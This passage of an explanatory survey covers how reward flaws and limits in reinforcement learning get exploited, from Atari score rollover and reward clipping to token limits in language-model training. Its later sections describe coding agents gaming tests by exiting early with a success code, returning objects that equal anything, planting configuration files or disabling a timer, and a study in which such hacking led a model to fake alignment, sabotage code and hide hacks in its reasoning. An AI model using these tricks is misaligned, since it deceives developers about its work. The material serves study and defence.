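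In Asterix, Olive most likely finished on 999,500 because it avoided further points. That score is exactly one 500-point item short of a million. Olive chooses the action that led to the highest return in any of its trial runs. At 999,500, a trial run that collects another 500-point item returns about −999,500, while one that avoids every item returns 0. Olive would therefore avoid items until the episode ended, at the latest after 18,000 actions, or 75 minutes of play. It doesn't have to learn this from experience, because the loss appears in the simulator before it happens in the game.

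A simpler planner in the same study, Rollout-IW, had the same maximum but an average of 919,580. Its 50 games would give that average if 46 ended at 999,500 and the other four at about 500 each. Those four might have ended in early deaths or soon after the score rolled over, and other combinations of scores could give the same average.

The planners were much less consistent in Video Pinball. Olive averaged 464,096, close to the average expected if the score rolled over freely, but its best score was 999,955. If the final scores had been spread evenly between zero and a million, the best of 50 would typically be about 980,000, and the chance of getting within 45 points of the limit would be about 0.2%. VAE-IW, the planner Olive is based on, reached 999,999, which would have a chance of about 1 in 20,000 under the same assumption. These planners probably avoided the rollover in at least some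 games. They may have failed in others because the ball keeps hitting targets even when more points would roll the score over.

R2D2, MuZero and Agent57 had to learn about the rollover by experiencing it. The score is visible on the screen, so a neural network could learn to recognise when it is close to a million. The agents' averages in Asterix and Video Pinball are consistent with avoiding points near the rollover, but don't prove it. A graph of the score during a single game would show whether an agent does this. If it does, the score should climb steadily to just below a million and then stay flat.

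Small differences between these scores are weak evidence of differences in skill. An agent with 999,999 points in Video Pinball may be no better than one with 981,792, and neither score shows how many points its agent could have earned with a working counter.

### When an overflow rewards the wrong behaviour

Agents in Asterix lose reward through the overflow, but in a case from the 1990s an overflow raised the scores of evolved programs. Lehman and colleagues retell the case in their collection of anecdotes about simulated evolution. Robert Feldt, a software researcher, was evolving programs to stop aircraft as they landed. Each aircraft hooked onto a cable, and the program controlled the brakes on the drums that held the cable. The scoring rule favoured a smooth stop with little force on the aircraft and its pilot.

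Feldt expected the problem to be difficult, but evolution produced almost perfect scores very quickly. Some of the programs braked so violently that a real landing would have been catastrophic. The force was too large for the simulator to store, so the number wrapped round and the simulator recorded a force of almost zero.

To see how this can happen, suppose the simulator stores force as an unsigned 16-bit integer, the safe limit is 20,000 units, and a lower peak force earns a better score. (These figures are made up.)

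| True peak force | Stored peak force | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 15,000 | Safe stop |
| 60,000 | 60,000 | Severe damage |
| 65,600 | 64 | Almost perfect stop |

As in Asterix, a very large number becomes a very small one. The effect on behaviour is the opposite because Asterix rewards high numbers and Feldt's scoring rule rewarded low ones. A designer can therefore check, for any stored quantity, whether the scoring rule would reward an overflow. If it would, a search program will tend to favour solutions that cause one. If not, the overflow is more likely to appear as a sudden failure in a system that had been working well.

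The search method also affects whether a program finds such an exploit. In the example, a learner that increases the force gradually from 15,000 gets worse scores all the way to 65,535, so it will probably return to lower forces. Evolution tries many programs at once, and a few may brake hard enough from the start to skip the bad scores. Lehman and colleagues note that Feldt's experience contributed to later work on using evolution to test software for bugs.

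A wider integer would have removed this exploit, but the designer should also reject any design whose force exceeds a realistic maximum. The simulator has to check the force before the number wraps, because the value after wrapping, 64 units, looks safe.

### Overflow and rounding in newer systems

Few published reports describe an overflow or rounding error in a newer simulator or training program that changed what an agent learned. One likely reason is that newer programs use wider integers. A signed 64-bit counter gaining a million points per second would take about 292,000 years to overflow.

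Much of the arithmetic in modern training uses floating-point numbers, which don't wrap. They store a limited number of significant digits together with a scale, and a result that is too large typically becomes infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives a special value called "not a number", which can spread through later calculations. Such failures are usually easier to notice than a plausible but wrong score.

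Rounding errors are harder to spot than overflow. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, but adding 1 to that leaves it unchanged. At 40 million, a score Go-Explore exceeded in Montezuma's Revenge, the format can represent only multiples of four. This does no harm in a game that awards points in hundreds, but a single-point reward would leave the running total unchanged.

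The limit is much lower for bfloat16, a 16-bit format that is common in neural network training. It can represent every whole number only up to 256. If a program uses this format to add up a survival bonus of 1 point per step, the total stops rising at 256. A robot that falls after 300 steps then has the same recorded return as one that stays up for 1,000. Keeping the total in a wider format avoids the problem.

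The shortage of reports is only weak evidence that such errors are rare. Published scores for Asterix showed the effects of rollover before Toromanoff and colleagues explained them. Toromanoff and colleagues noticed the problem because their agent's scores collapsed while it was playing almost perfectly. A rounding error that slightly lowers every return would give researchers much less reason to look for a bug.

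## Clipped rewards and capped resources

An unintended limit, such as a total that stops rising at 256, makes different results look the same. Designers also set limits on purpose, to keep learning stable or to stop a program from running too long. A limit can apply to a single reward, an episode's total reward, or a resource such as processor time.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for a small parcel and 50 for a large one, and loses 5 for each collision.

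| Limit | Results that look the same | What becomes free |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points per reward | A small parcel and a large one | Leaving the large parcels behind |
| 100 points per episode, applied to the final total | 10 small parcels with no collisions, and 14 with eight collisions | Up to eight collisions, after four extra parcels |
| 60 seconds of motor time | Finishing in two minutes, and standing still for an hour on the way | Any delay with the motors off |

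The designer can correct the problem with the cap on the total by limiting the points for parcels to 100 and subtracting the collision penalties afterwards, so that the careless robot ends with 60. A cap on the total can be useful because it limits what an agent can earn from a loop. In the earlier racing example, looping until time ran out earned 500 points and finishing earned 200. If the agent could earn no more than 100 points per race from targets, finishing would score higher than looping until time ran out, although the agent would still score more by looping for 200 steps before finishing.

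### Why Atari agents learned from clipped rewards

A neural network changes its weights after each prediction error, and larger errors cause larger changes. In Pong every reward is 1 or −1, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) explain in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that doubling the scale of the rewards quadruples the changes to a network's lower layers. A learning rate that suits Pong could therefore cause destructively large changes in Ms. Pac-Man. They measured the typical update size in 57 games and found that, excluding the most extreme games, it varied by a factor of more than a million with the original rewards and almost 10,000 with clipped rewards. DQN's developers also clipped the prediction errors.

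Most rewards in Atari games are either zero or too large to fit between −1 and 1. An agent whose rewards are clipped to this range therefore learns to collect as many rewards as possible, whatever their size. This often works well, but in Bowling it can rank the worse of two policies higher. In a simplified version of the game, for example, there are ten frames, each pin is worth 1 point, and the agent gets a second ball unless it knocks down all ten pins with the first (a strike). The agent receives its points after every ball, and there are no bonuses.

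| Policy | Balls | Points | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strike in every frame | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| One pin with every ball | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The agent that bowls strikes scores five times as many points but earns half the clipped reward. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent learned to avoid strikes and spares. The difference is even larger in the real game, where, by their account, ten strikes in a row produce a single reward of 300, which is clipped to 1.

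The reversal depends on the second ball. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) considers a version with a single throw, in which every policy that hits at least one pin is equally good after clipping. The agent in that version has no reason to avoid a strike, though it also has no reason to improve its aim.

Published scores fit this account. Rainbow averaged 30 points in Bowling, while an agent that acts at random scores 23 or 35, depending on the paper.

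In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost and a 25-point pellet both give a clipped reward of 1. Pellets are plentiful and don't move, so the agent gains little by chasing ghosts. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that an agent trained on clipped rewards did not favor ghosts over pellets, while one trained on unclipped rewards learned to chase ghosts.

Clipping also shrinks large penalties. If a shortcut earns two rewards of 1 and then a penalty of 100, its true return is −98, but its clipped return is 1 because the penalty is clipped to −1. A designer who relies on a large penalty to keep an agent away from danger has to check that it is still large enough after clipping.

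### Pop-Art: rescaling the learner's targets

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art, which leaves the rewards alone and rescales the targets for the learner's estimates. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets, and the network learns to predict

(y − μ) / σ

instead of the target y. If μ is 400 and σ is 800, a target of 25 becomes −0.47 and one of 1,600 becomes 1.5. Every target goes through the same subtraction and division, so the larger one stays larger.

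The mean and standard deviation change as the agent improves, which would change what the network's outputs stand for. Suppose μ is 0 and σ is 10, so an output of 2 for some state stands for 20 points. If a few very large rewards then move μ to 50 and σ to 100, the same output would stand for 2 × 100 + 50 = 250 points, although the agent has learned nothing new about that state. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the network's last layer at the same time, so the output becomes −0.3, which still stands for 20 points.

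A single huge reward also has a limited effect, because it raises σ before the network learns from it. If each new target has a weight of 0.0001 in the running averages, the rescaled target is always between −100 and 100.

Subtracting μ does not favour long or short episodes the way adding a constant to every reward can, because the learner converts its estimates back into points before it bootstraps from them.

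### The transformed Bellman operator

Pohlen and colleagues shrink large values with a fixed function instead:

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

The transformation turns the pellet's 25 points into about 4.3 and the ghost's 1,600 into about 55, so the ghost is worth about 13 pellets instead of 64.

It matters where the learner applies this function. Compare ten rewards of 1 with a single reward of 20, without discounting. If the program shrank each reward separately and added up the results, the ten small rewards would come to 4.2 and the large one to 3.8, so the order would be wrong. Shrinking the totals gives 2.4 for the small rewards and 3.8 for the large one, which is the right order. Pohlen and colleagues therefore use the target

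h(r + γh⁻¹(Q(s′, a′))),

where Q(s′, a′) is the network's shrunken estimate for the best action a′ in the next state s′. The inverse function h⁻¹ converts that estimate back into points, the learner discounts it and adds the reward r, and h shrinks the result. This replaces the usual calculation of a target from the next state's value, known as the Bellman operator.

They prove that this method keeps the best policy when the same action in the same state always has the same result. It may not do so when results are random. Suppose a safe action gives 10 points, and a gamble gives either 24 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 12 points on average, but its average after shrinking is 2.1, compared with 2.4 for the safe action, so the learner would choose the safe action. This matters in practice because Toromanoff and colleagues, following Machado and colleagues, make the Atari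 emulator repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, which adds this kind of randomness.

For random environments, Pohlen and colleagues prove only that repeated updates settle on a single answer when γ is below a threshold, which is about 0.02 for their function. They used a γ of 0.999, which the proof doesn't cover, so the evidence that the method works in such environments comes from experiments.

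Their agent averaged 216 points in Bowling, more than the human expert's 149. This result doesn't isolate the function's effect, because the agent also learned from the expert's demonstrations and gave more weight to distant rewards than most agents do. In a separate test on six games, removing the function made the agent significantly worse. Replacing it with Pop-Art also gave worse results overall, possibly because the training data contained large rewards from the start, before Pop-Art's averages had adjusted.

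### Games that score worse without clipping

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested Pop-Art with Double DQN, a refinement of DQN. The scores with clipping come from an earlier paper that also allowed 30 minutes of play.

| Game | Random agent | Human | Clipped rewards | Pop-Art, no clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 68 | 102 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
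| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |
| Wizard of Wor | 564 | 4,757 | 7,492 | 483 |

Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference was close to zero. Without clipping, the agent performed far better in some games and far worse in others.

In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and takes the player to the next level. The agent with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and scored more over a whole game. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that the Pop-Art agent scored less partly because it was short-sighted. Both agents used a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, so they gave little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away.

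In a made-up example, one policy rushes ahead and earns 120 points a second for 40 seconds before it dies. Another plays cautiously and earns 80 points a second for 100 seconds. The agent acts 15 times a second.

| Policy | Total score | Return with γ = 0.99 | Return with γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush ahead | 4,800 | 855 | 3,640 |
| Play safe | 8,000 | 572 | 4,170 |

With γ at 0.99, an agent that sees the true rewards should rush ahead, even though the safer policy scores higher. Clipping can hide the extra points for rushing and so push the agent towards the safer policy. The distortions from clipping and discounting then partly cancel out, and removing only one lowers the score. A designer who removes clipping should therefore also reconsider the discount factor.

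Short-sightedness doesn't easily explain the scores in Star Gunner and Wizard of Wor, where the Pop-Art agent did worse than a random one. Even an agent that plans only a few seconds ahead should beat random play in a shooting game, so learning probably failed there for some other reason.

### Clipping in robots and language-model agents

Clipping may do less harm when the large rewards carry little information that the agent needs. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, trained agents on seven simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and steadying a humanoid. Designers often penalise the square of a robot's speed in such tasks, so a robot that tumbles at ten times the normal speed receives 100 times the penalty. The agents learned to reach the target, brake and stay there without any speed penalty,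 and large penalties generally made them worse. Zhang and colleagues argue that this sensitivity to large penalties helps explain why clipping works in practice. But if the penalty is there to protect the motors, clipping can give a damaging speed the same penalty as a brisk one, much as legged_gym's floor at zero removes information about how bad a movement was.

Clipping can also break reward shaping. Suppose a language-model agent earns an extra 0.2 for each of three steps towards a goal and loses 0.6 if it undoes them all at once. The agent gains nothing by repeating this cycle, because the rewards add up to zero. If the program clips each reward to between −0.3 and 0.3, the agent loses only 0.3 for undoing the steps, so it gains 0.3 each time it repeats the cycle.

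*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often this happened in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. The agents broke and repaired something in 1.2 to 1.5% of 57,600 training episodes. On average, clipping removed slightly more reward than it added, so the agents don't seem to have exploited it. The paper notes that these figures don't prove that agents could never exploit it.

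### Programs that slept forever

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolution. It changes the faulty program, runs each version on a set of tests, and favours the versions that pass the most. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, credit GenProg with showing that a program can automatically produce useful repairs for non-trivial bugs.

Some of the changes GenProg makes to a program cause it to run forever, so the researchers on one project limited how much processor time a program could use. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses almost no processor time, so it can run for days under a 10-second limit that would stop a program computing in an endless loop.

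Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, lists the same behaviour in his lecture *Automated Program Repair*. Neither account gives the sleeping programs' scores. A program that never produces output should fail most tests, so these programs may have gained nothing except escaping the limit. They would still have delayed the search, which was what the researchers wanted to prevent.

The researchers cared about how long they had to wait, but they measured processor time. The two rise together in a program that computes until it finishes, so limiting processor time worked for ordinary faults. It failed once the search produced a program that slept, because sleeping takes up elapsed time but almost no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would catch both this program and an endless loop. But elapsed time also includes delays caused by other software on the same computer, so a correct repair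 might fail on a busy machine. Using both limits, with a generous allowance for elapsed time, avoids most of this problem.

A limit also has to cover every stage at which a program can use the resource. According to Weimer's lecture, GenProg's developers had prepared for endless loops during the tests but not during compilation, the step that turns source code into a runnable program. Compiling some language interpreters involves running part of their own code, so a bad change can make compilation loop forever. Other modified programs kept allocating memory until the operating system began shutting down programs at random, including GenProg.

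Rules meant to save computing time can fail in the same way. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nick Cheney and others evolved soft robots made of simulated cells. The simulator estimated the time step it needed from the number of cells, so it took larger steps for smaller robots. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, which made the steps so large that part of a robot could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed that part back out with a strong force, and the robot used these pushes to vibrate across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

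## Token limits and exit codes in the training of language models

Developers of language models also set limits to save computing time. A model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a long chain of reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Training programs therefore cut off any response that reaches a maximum length. This usually happens before the model has given its final answer, so the developer has to decide how to score the unfinished response.

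### Scoring a group of answers

In mathematics and programming, software can check a model's work by comparing its final answer with a known one or by running tests on its code. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular algorithm for learning from such checks, makes the model answer the same question several times. It then compares each answer's reward r_i with the average reward of the group:

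A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

Training makes answers with a positive difference, or advantage, more likely and those with a negative one less likely. GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but that doesn't change its sign.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times. Two answers are right, four are wrong, and two are cut off at the token limit. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If truncated answers also score 0, the group's average is 2/8, or 1/4. If the program leaves them out, the average of the other six is 2/6, or 1/3.

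| Answer | Advantage if truncated answers score 0 | Advantage if they are left out |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +3/4 | +2/3 |
| Wrong | −1/4 | −1/3 |
| Truncated | −1/4 | None |

Leaving out truncated answers is called overlong filtering. The name comes from *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system built by ByteDance and Tsinghua University. A program can also count truncated answers as zeros in the average reward but skip the update for them. If that average is 1/4, right answers get +3/4 and wrong ones get −1/4.

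Scoring a truncated answer as wrong treats the token limit as a termination, although the model might have finished correctly with another thousand tokens. GRPO doesn't estimate future reward, so it can't bootstrap where the answer is cut off. It can only count the answer as a failure or ignore it.

### Why filtering can favour running over the limit

With filtering, a wrong answer has an advantage of −1/3 and a truncated one has no effect on training. This can make overruns more common. For example, suppose the model has three approaches to the question, one leading to a right answer, one to a wrong answer and one to an overrun, and the group of eight reflects how often it uses each. Every answer multiplies the weight of its approach by e^(0.3A), where A is the answer's advantage, and the program then rescales the weights to total 100%.

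| Approach | Before the update | After, if truncated answers score 0 | After, with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 25% | 40.1% | 38.9% |
| Wrong answer | 50% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| Overrun | 25% | 22.0% | 26.1% |

With filtering, the update moves probability away from the wrong approach, and some of it goes to the overruns even though they received no reward. This happens because the question is hard. If four answers were right and only two wrong, the same calculation with filtering would cut the share of overruns from 25% to 21.5%.

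If overruns increase during real training, there are two possible explanations. The model may have started repeating itself for some unrelated reason, and with filtering, nothing in the training discourages it. Or the model may have learned to run over the limit mainly on questions it would otherwise get wrong, much like the Tennis agent that never serves.

The right fix depends on the explanation. If the problem is a missing correction, a penalty for repetition should be enough. A model that has learned to escape could avoid that penalty by filling the space with varied text, so the overrun itself would have to be penalized. A developer could tell the explanations apart by comparing questions that need equally long answers but differ in how often the model gets them right. A missing correction should produce similar overruns on both, whereas an escape should produce more on the questions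 the model tends to get wrong.

### Conflicting results on truncated answers

*DAPO* argues for filtering because a penalty for truncation can punish sound reasoning just for being long, which may confuse the model about whether its reasoning was valid. The developers trained a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. Plain GRPO scored 30%, and adding filtering raised this to 36%. Four more techniques brought the score to 50%. Because the developers added the techniques one after another, the six-point gain measures how much filtering helps plain GRPO. Removing filtering from the finished system might lower the score by more or less than six points.

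Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, compared filtering with a negative reward for truncated answers at four stages of training, each with a higher limit. Their model had 7 billion parameters. Filtering clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, when about 30% of answers initially ran over. The benefit was smaller at 16,000 tokens and almost gone at 24,000. At 32,000, the model trained with filtering was worse:

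| Benchmark | Filtering, tested at 32,000 tokens | Penalty, tested at 32,000 | Filtering, tested at 64,000 | Penalty, tested at 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The leads of 0.6 and 1.2 points in mathematics could be chance, since Liu and colleagues put the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points. The lead of about three points on the newer set of programming problems is stronger evidence. It persists when the model has twice as many tokens to answer, so the penalty did more than teach the model to fit its answers into the test's limit.

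In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft found no benefit from filtering out truncated answers. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model that could run Python code while it reasoned, with limits of 8,000 and then 12,000 tokens. Filtering increased the share of answers that ran over the limit. They suggest that many of these answers were repetitive and that the model received no signal to stop. They didn't test whether the model was also running over the limit to avoid hard questions. They went back to penalising truncated answers. The share that ran over the 8,000-token limit still rose above 10% several times, but it fell again within a few updates.

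Liu and colleagues and Shang and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about a limit of 8,000 tokens. The length of the models' answers at the start of training may explain this. The model that benefited from filtering had learned from the long answers of a much larger model and averaged more than 5,000 tokens per answer, so the limit probably cut off a lot of sound reasoning. The other model's answers began at about 1,000 tokens, so one that reached 8,000 was more likely to be stuck in a loop. On this account, the benefit of filtering depends on how much sound reasoning the limit cuts off, which varies with the model and the questions as well as the number of tokens. This would also explain why filtering helped less as Liu and colleagues raised the limit.

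Two smaller comparisons also found that filtering lengthened answers. *VL Norm* (2025) tested several methods on an arithmetic puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model, and filtering produced the longest answers without improving accuracy. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) found a modest increase in length, and accuracy fell as answers grew.

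A developer can also replace the sudden penalty at the limit with a gradual one. In the *DAPO* system, an answer can have up to 16,384 tokens without penalty. The penalty then grows steadily until it reaches 1 point at the maximum of 20,480. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1 before the penalty, so at 18,432 tokens a right answer earns 0.5 and a wrong one −1.5. A right answer close to the maximum earns about 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong one.

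This penalty works badly with filtering. A wrong answer of 20,000 tokens would earn −1.88, but if the model kept writing for another 480 tokens, the program would discard the answer and its penalty. A developer who wants to discourage long answers should therefore apply the full penalty to truncated ones too. In the *VL Norm* experiment, a gradual penalty produced the shortest answers, but it limited the model's exploration and didn't raise its accuracy.

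### Bonuses for longer answers

Models often write longer answers as they get better at reasoning, and some researchers have tried to speed this up by rewarding length directly. Chen and colleagues tested the reward

R = L/L_max + C,

where L is the length of the answer, L_max is the limit, and C is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Every right answer earns more than every wrong one, so the reward looks safe. But suppose the model can finish a question at half the limit with probability p of being right. It earns 1.5 if it is right and −0.5 if it is wrong, which makes 2p − 0.5 on average. An answer that runs into the limit gets the full length bonus and counts as wrong, so it earns 1 − 1 = 0. Whenever p is below one quarter, the model does better by not finishing.

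On easy questions, the reward also pushes the model towards the limit. A right answer that just fits earns almost 2 points, but one that runs slightly over gets 0.

In the experiment, the model's answers quickly grew longer, it completed fewer of them, and its accuracy fell. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that with the same formula, the limit was cutting off 52.9% of another model's answers after 54 training steps.

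One of the bonuses Chen and colleagues tested did not hurt accuracy. It rewarded words that often accompany careful reasoning, such as "wait" and "verify", and stopped growing after 20 of them. The model could still have added these words without reasoning any better, but after the 20th it gained nothing by continuing up to the token limit. Chen and colleagues conclude that longer answers result from better reasoning and don't cause it.

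Xin and colleagues instead used a length bonus that peaks at half the token limit. An answer gets 0.75 points at a quarter of the limit, 1 at half, 0.5 at three quarters and −1 at the limit. Their reward combined this bonus with a check for correct formatting and ignored whether the answer was right. One 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.8% on three mathematics tests, compared with 53.0% when it was rewarded for correct answers. They argue that the model could already do the mathematics and needed only to present it properly. A model from the Llama family scored 35.7% with the same reward, compared with 38.7% when it was rewarded for correct answers. Xin and colleagues still found answers that repeated phrases, possibly because this earned a larger bonus.

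Other teams have also seen models pad their answers. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used a reward that penalized wrong answers less the longer they were. After enough training, the model lengthened its answers to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. The repetition was worst when the model's accuracy was low, since it then had more penalties to reduce. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which trained a medical model, also found that bonuses for length led to repeated phrases.

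Both teams added a penalty for repetition. The program in *Gazal-R1* counts the distinct three-word sequences in an answer. If the model writes "wait let me check" three times in a row, the 12 words contain ten three-word sequences, only four of them distinct. In the experiment from *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, a penalty of this sort improved accuracy and shortened the answers. It worked best when the program applied it to the repeated tokens, which marked where the model had gone wrong.

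Such a penalty can also lower the reward for good answers. Shang and colleagues used a similar count to discard repetitive answers, and the model's reasoning scores dropped. Some of the discarded answers contained two nearly identical pieces of code that the model had run with different inputs to check a result. The researchers concluded that word counts can't reliably distinguish padding from careful checking, and rewarded only the final answer.

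### Programs that end before the tests do

When a language model learns to write code, the reward usually comes from running tests on its program. Every program returns a number called an exit code when it stops, and by convention 0 means success. Test software often runs the submitted program in the same process as the tests. If the program ends that process with exit code 0 before any test has finished, a scoring script that checks only the exit code records a pass. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) lists early exits with a success code among the known ways to hack coding rewards.

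Protecting the test files doesn't prevent this, since the program never touches them. The mistake is treating the absence of a failure as a success, which is also why an agent that does nothing can pass some benchmarks.

Training reinforces an early exit most strongly on problems the model can't solve. If the model submits 16 programs for such a problem and all of them fail without exiting early, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. If one exits early, the average reward is 1/16, so that program has an advantage of 15/16 and each of the others has −1/16. Training therefore strongly reinforces the trick even if the model finds it only once, by chance. Once all 16 programs exit early, the advantages return to zero and training neither strengthens nor weakens the trick. A developer who looks only at the pass rate would then think the model solves every problem.

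The timer is another weak point in tests that measure speed. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a test in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The program found and returned the correct result that the scoring software had already computed. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish.

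That step matters because a program hands work to a graphics processor and carries on without waiting. If the calculation takes 50 milliseconds and handing it over takes 0.05, a timer that doesn't wait stops after 0.05 milliseconds, and the program appears 1,000 times faster than it is. GenProg's sleeping programs exploited a similar gap between measured and elapsed time. But o3's program created the gap by changing how the scoring software worked, so it is also a case of reward tampering.

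### What else a model learns from hacking its tests

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may also start to behave badly elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about ways to hack coding tests, either in its instructions or in artificial documents during earlier training. They then trained it on programming tasks used to train Anthropic's real models, and it learned to use the hacks.

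The model's behaviour also changed in situations unrelated to passing tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When it worked as a coding agent, it sometimes tried to sabotage the code, including the code for the study. Standard safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent.

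One remedy was to tell the model during training that hacking the tests was acceptable. It still learned the hacks, but the bad behaviour no longer spread to other situations. This suggests that the spread depends partly on whether the model has learned to see the hacks as forbidden. The researchers supplied the hacks deliberately, so the study shows that a loophole in a scoring program can have such effects, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

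### How hacks spread between coding agents

Hacks can also spread between models when agents work together. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four openly available models with a scoring program that had three known weaknesses. A submission could exit early with a success code, return an object that counted as equal to anything, or include a configuration file that changed the reported results.

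The researchers also scored every submission with a stricter test program that was not used in training. It called the submitted function directly and compared the output with the expected answer, so a submission that exited early returned nothing and failed. They counted a submission as a hack only if it contained one of the three tricks, passed the lenient tests and failed the strict ones. This excludes suspicious code that made no difference to the result.

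All four models learned to hack. When the instructions described the tricks but prohibited them, the models started hacking later and did it less. In another version, the instructions didn't mention hacking, and the models knew about the tricks only from artificial documents in their earlier training. Two of the models, from the Gemma and Llama families, came to rely mainly on early exits. A developer who read only their written reasoning would have missed nearly every hack, because the reasoning concealed or disguised it.

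Hu and colleagues then took two of the trained models and showed their accepted programs to other models as examples. The examples came from different tasks, so the other models couldn't copy a solution, only the approach. After ten examples, the share of new programs that were hacks varied widely:

| Model that saw the examples | Examples mainly with configuration files | Examples mainly with early exits |
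|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

As Hu and colleagues suggest, the configuration files probably spread more easily because they look like ordinary test setup that a programmer might reuse. A bare exit command has no obvious connection with the task. Most of the smaller models also had rates near zero, but perhaps only because they couldn't recognise or reproduce the trick.

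Testing only first attempts can miss hacks that appear under pressure to fix a failure. After seeing ten examples with configuration files, GPT-5.5 went on to hack in 24.9% of cases where its first program failed and it received the error report. Because this rate covers only tasks where the first attempt failed, it isn't directly comparable with the 0.4% in the table.

The researchers also arranged agents in chains, where each one learned from the accepted programs of the one before. Whether a hack spreads along such a chain depends on how often honest programs succeed. Suppose each agent sees k examples and a small fraction x of the accepted programs are hacks. The chance that an agent sees a hack is then about kx. If it copies the trick with probability θ, and solves a task honestly with probability u, the fraction of hacks among the next set of accepted programs is about kθx/u. Each step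 therefore multiplies the fraction by

R = kθ/u.

The hack dies out if R is below 1 and spreads if R is above 1. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, R is 0.625 for tasks that the agents solve 80% of the time, so the hack's share falls from 1% to about 0.6%. For tasks that they solve only 20% of the time, R is 2.5, and the share grows from 1% to about 2.5%. The chance of copying is the same in both cases, but the agents produce fewer legitimate solutions on hard tasks, so hacks make up a larger share of the programs.

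Gemini 3.1 Pro's early exits spread in this way on hard tasks, even after the model that started the chain was no longer part of it. The comments justifying the exits became more frequent and more persuasive along the chain. Several other models hacked more often when given the sixth agent's programs as examples than when given the original programs. Among tasks where the first attempt failed, for example, Llama-3.3-70B hacked in 38.1% after seeing ten of the sixth agent's programs, compared with none after seeing ten of the original ones.

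Hacks also spread through written plans. A model that had learned to use configuration files wrote plans for other agents to turn into code. Every agent tested produced some hacks, at rates of up to 40.9%, compared with at most 1% when an untrained model of the same type wrote the plans. Early exits spread much less, reaching at most 6.1%.

The scoring program's mistake can also affect how a team divides its work. Some models that assigned tasks to other agents chose the hacking agent more often than an honest version because the hacking agent's record showed more passes. When another model combined several agents' programs into a final version, hacks sometimes survived if none of the honest programs had passed, but almost disappeared if at least one had.

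The tricks may spread less easily in practice than they did in the experiments. The hacking models had studied documents about the tricks and then practised them for 500 training steps. Models that had only the documents or only the practice passed on almost nothing. The other agents also saw examples that the scoring program had marked as successful. But that last condition would arise naturally in a team of coding agents that shares code and relies on a faulty test suite.

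Agents produced fewer hacks when asked to review their own code, but most still produced some. Separate reviewers blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that a program had passed the lenient tests.

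## How to find these loopholes

Reviewing agents' programs one at a time reveals a loophole only after an agent has used it, but developers can also look for loopholes before training starts. The easiest method is to read the code and do some arithmetic, which doesn't require an agent.

### Reading the code for ranges, caps and endings

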